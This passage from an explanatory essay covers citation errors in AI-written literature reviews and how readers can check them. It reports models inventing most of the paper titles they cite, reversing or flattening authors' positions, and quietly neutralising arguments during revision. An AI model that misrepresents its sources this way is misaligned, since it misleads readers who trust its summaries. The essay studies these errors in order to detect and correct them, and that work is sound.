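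The study also checked whether the cited papers exist. Models without a search tool invented 78 to 98 percent of the titles they cited, while OpenScholar invented none in its computer science and biomedicine reviews. But a system can still misreport a real paper. ScholarQABench also scores citation quality, which should catch some clear inversions and unsupported claims, but not flattening.

OpenScholar costs 1 to 5 cents per review, but it relies on open-access papers, so it may miss a critic's reply to a free paper if the reply is behind a paywall. *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, an evaluation of an AI-written review of research on training one limb to strengthen the other, found that the model had similarly used mostly free articles and almost entirely neglected those in subscription journals.

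### Checking a draft and revising it

A model that reviews its own draft may repeat its own mistakes. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that reviewing agents often rely on the same evidence as the writing agent, so they check whether the report is internally consistent and miss earlier errors. If the notes wrongly record that Lind supports a national increase, the reviewer will approve a report that repeats the error.

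Going back to the source works better, as it did in Zyskind's test when the systems checked the papers one at a time.

A checker needs to test whether a passage supports the particular sentence that cites it. *VeriCite* (2025), which describes a citation system unrelated to the dataset of the same name, includes prompts for drafting an answer with citations, checking passages for evidence and merging the cited statements. One prompt has the model decide whether a passage is helpful for answering the question. Lind's rejection of Okafor's proposal would pass that test for a question about the national minimum wage, even if the draft said that Lind supported the proposal. The merging step needs its own check because Hirsch and colleagues found that many of the errors arose when sources were combined.

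Even a good support check can pass a sentence that matches one passage but misrepresents the author's overall position. Suppose a paragraph on economists who favor a national increase includes the sentence "Lind finds that small increases probably did not reduce employment in two states." The sentence is accurate, and Lind's first sentence supports it, but its place in the paragraph implies that Lind favors a national increase, as Okafor does. A checker would need the whole paragraph and Lind's whole text to catch this.

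Automatic revision can also damage correct sentences. When errors are rare, most of the sentences a judge flags may be correct, so a system that rewrote all of them would change more good sentences than bad ones. Adding hedges to the correct ones would make the authors sound less sure than they are. It would be safer to have a person check the flagged sentences, or to have the system reread the source before changing anything.

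### Linking claims to passages and keeping conflicts visible

Rasheed and colleagues want research systems to link every key claim to its source passage and record how the two are related. They argue that ordinary search can't supply this relation. It usually ranks texts by similarity to the query, and a paper showing that a treatment works looks much like one showing that it doesn't, since both mention the same treatment and symptom.

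For the claim "The national minimum wage should rise", such a record might look like this:

| Author | Relation to the claim | Passage |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor | Supports | Okafor's own argument for the increase |
| Lind | Rejects | "I reject that proposal." |

A report would conflict with the record if it cited Lind in support, and would have an obvious gap if it left Lind out. This is the only automated remedy here aimed directly at lost disagreement, so it could catch flattening as well as inversion. Rasheed and colleagues propose to measure how much of a report has such links, whether they are sound, whether conflicts stay visible, and how much effort an audit takes.

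Their paper mainly argues for building such systems, so it is hard to say how much the systems would help. Somebody still has to label each relation correctly, and models don't label support and contrast very consistently. A wrong label would also be worse than a missing one, because it would look as if someone had checked it.

### What readers notice

All of these systems leave some errors for the reader to find, but users rarely open the cited pages. Researchers who use AI for literature reviews may be more careful. Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues interviewed eight of them for *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025). They described checking as necessary but slow. One pasted the titles that ChatGPT gave into Google Scholar, which shows whether a paper exists but not whether ChatGPT has described it correctly. Another liked NotebookLM because it links to the relevant place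 in the paper, which makes the description easier to check.

Several participants also noticed that meanings changed when a model revised their text. Citations moved to sentences they didn't belong to, and arguments became more neutral. One complained that unless the prompt includes "according to the author", the model adds its own interpretation, and a reader who doesn't know the paper can't tell. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these problems are, but they suggest that a citation can be right in the first draft and wrong in the last, so it is best to check the final version.

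A quick read probably won't reveal much misstatement. The experts in *Peer-reviewed by human experts* generally thought the AI-written review was good at first glance, but on closer reading they found substantial weaknesses, and all of them named the references as the worst part. Style is not a reliable guide either. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed abstracts to 69 people with a background in machine learning. The participants felt confident but could not reliably tell which abstracts a model had written or edited, and they rated the model-edited ones as the most trustworthy. The experiment didn't test whether they could spot a misstated finding, but it suggests that readers trust polished writing more.

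### How to check a citation

A reader who has the source can check for all five errors. It is better to read the source before the summary, because someone who has just read "Lind supports the increase" may look for words that fit that claim.

1. Find the passage in the source itself, not in someone else's account of it.
2. Write down whose claim it is, what it says, whether the author accepts it, rejects it or leaves it open, and how strongly.
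3. Read the sentences around it and the author's conclusion, in case the author is describing someone else's view or later limits the claim.
4. Compare these notes with the citing sentence and with the point it is used to make.

For Okafor's proposal, the notes would read "Okafor's claim; raise the national minimum wage; Lind rejects it; no hedging." Comparing them with the sentence "Lind examines Okafor's proposal" shows that the sentence leaves out Lind's rejection. If the first step finds no passage, the citation is probably unsupported.

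### How many citations to check

Few people will do this for every reference in a long report, but a random sample can show whether the report has a serious problem. If a share p of the citations is seriously wrong and a reader checks n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Baethge and Jergas estimated that 8 percent of quotations in medical journals contain major errors. At that rate, the chance of finding at least one major error is 95 percent with 36 checks (1 − 0.92³⁶) and 57 percent with 10. At five minutes each, 36 checks take three hours.

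The formula assumes a very large number of citations. In a report with 40 citations, 3 of them seriously wrong, checking 25 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 3. A journal editor could use the same arithmetic to decide how many references in a manuscript to check.

It also assumes that the reader recognizes every error. Someone who notices 70 percent of them would need 52 checks instead of 36. For rarer errors such as contradictions, which Seo and colleagues found at a rate of 1.1 percent, a reader would need 271 checks to have a 95 percent chance of encountering one.

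Finding no errors in 36 checks means only that an error rate of 8 percent or more is unlikely. And finding one error doesn't fix the others. It makes sense to check the citations that the report's conclusions depend on, whether or not they come up in the sample.

For those few, the best check may be to ask the cited author. Wakeling's survey suggests that many authors would be willing. A short request could quote the sentence and ask whether it gets the author's claim, direction and strength right, and whether it leaves out any important criticism. That would cover every type of error, including flattening. Some authors won't answer, but a reply could be as short as "I'm against it", which is all Lind would need to say.
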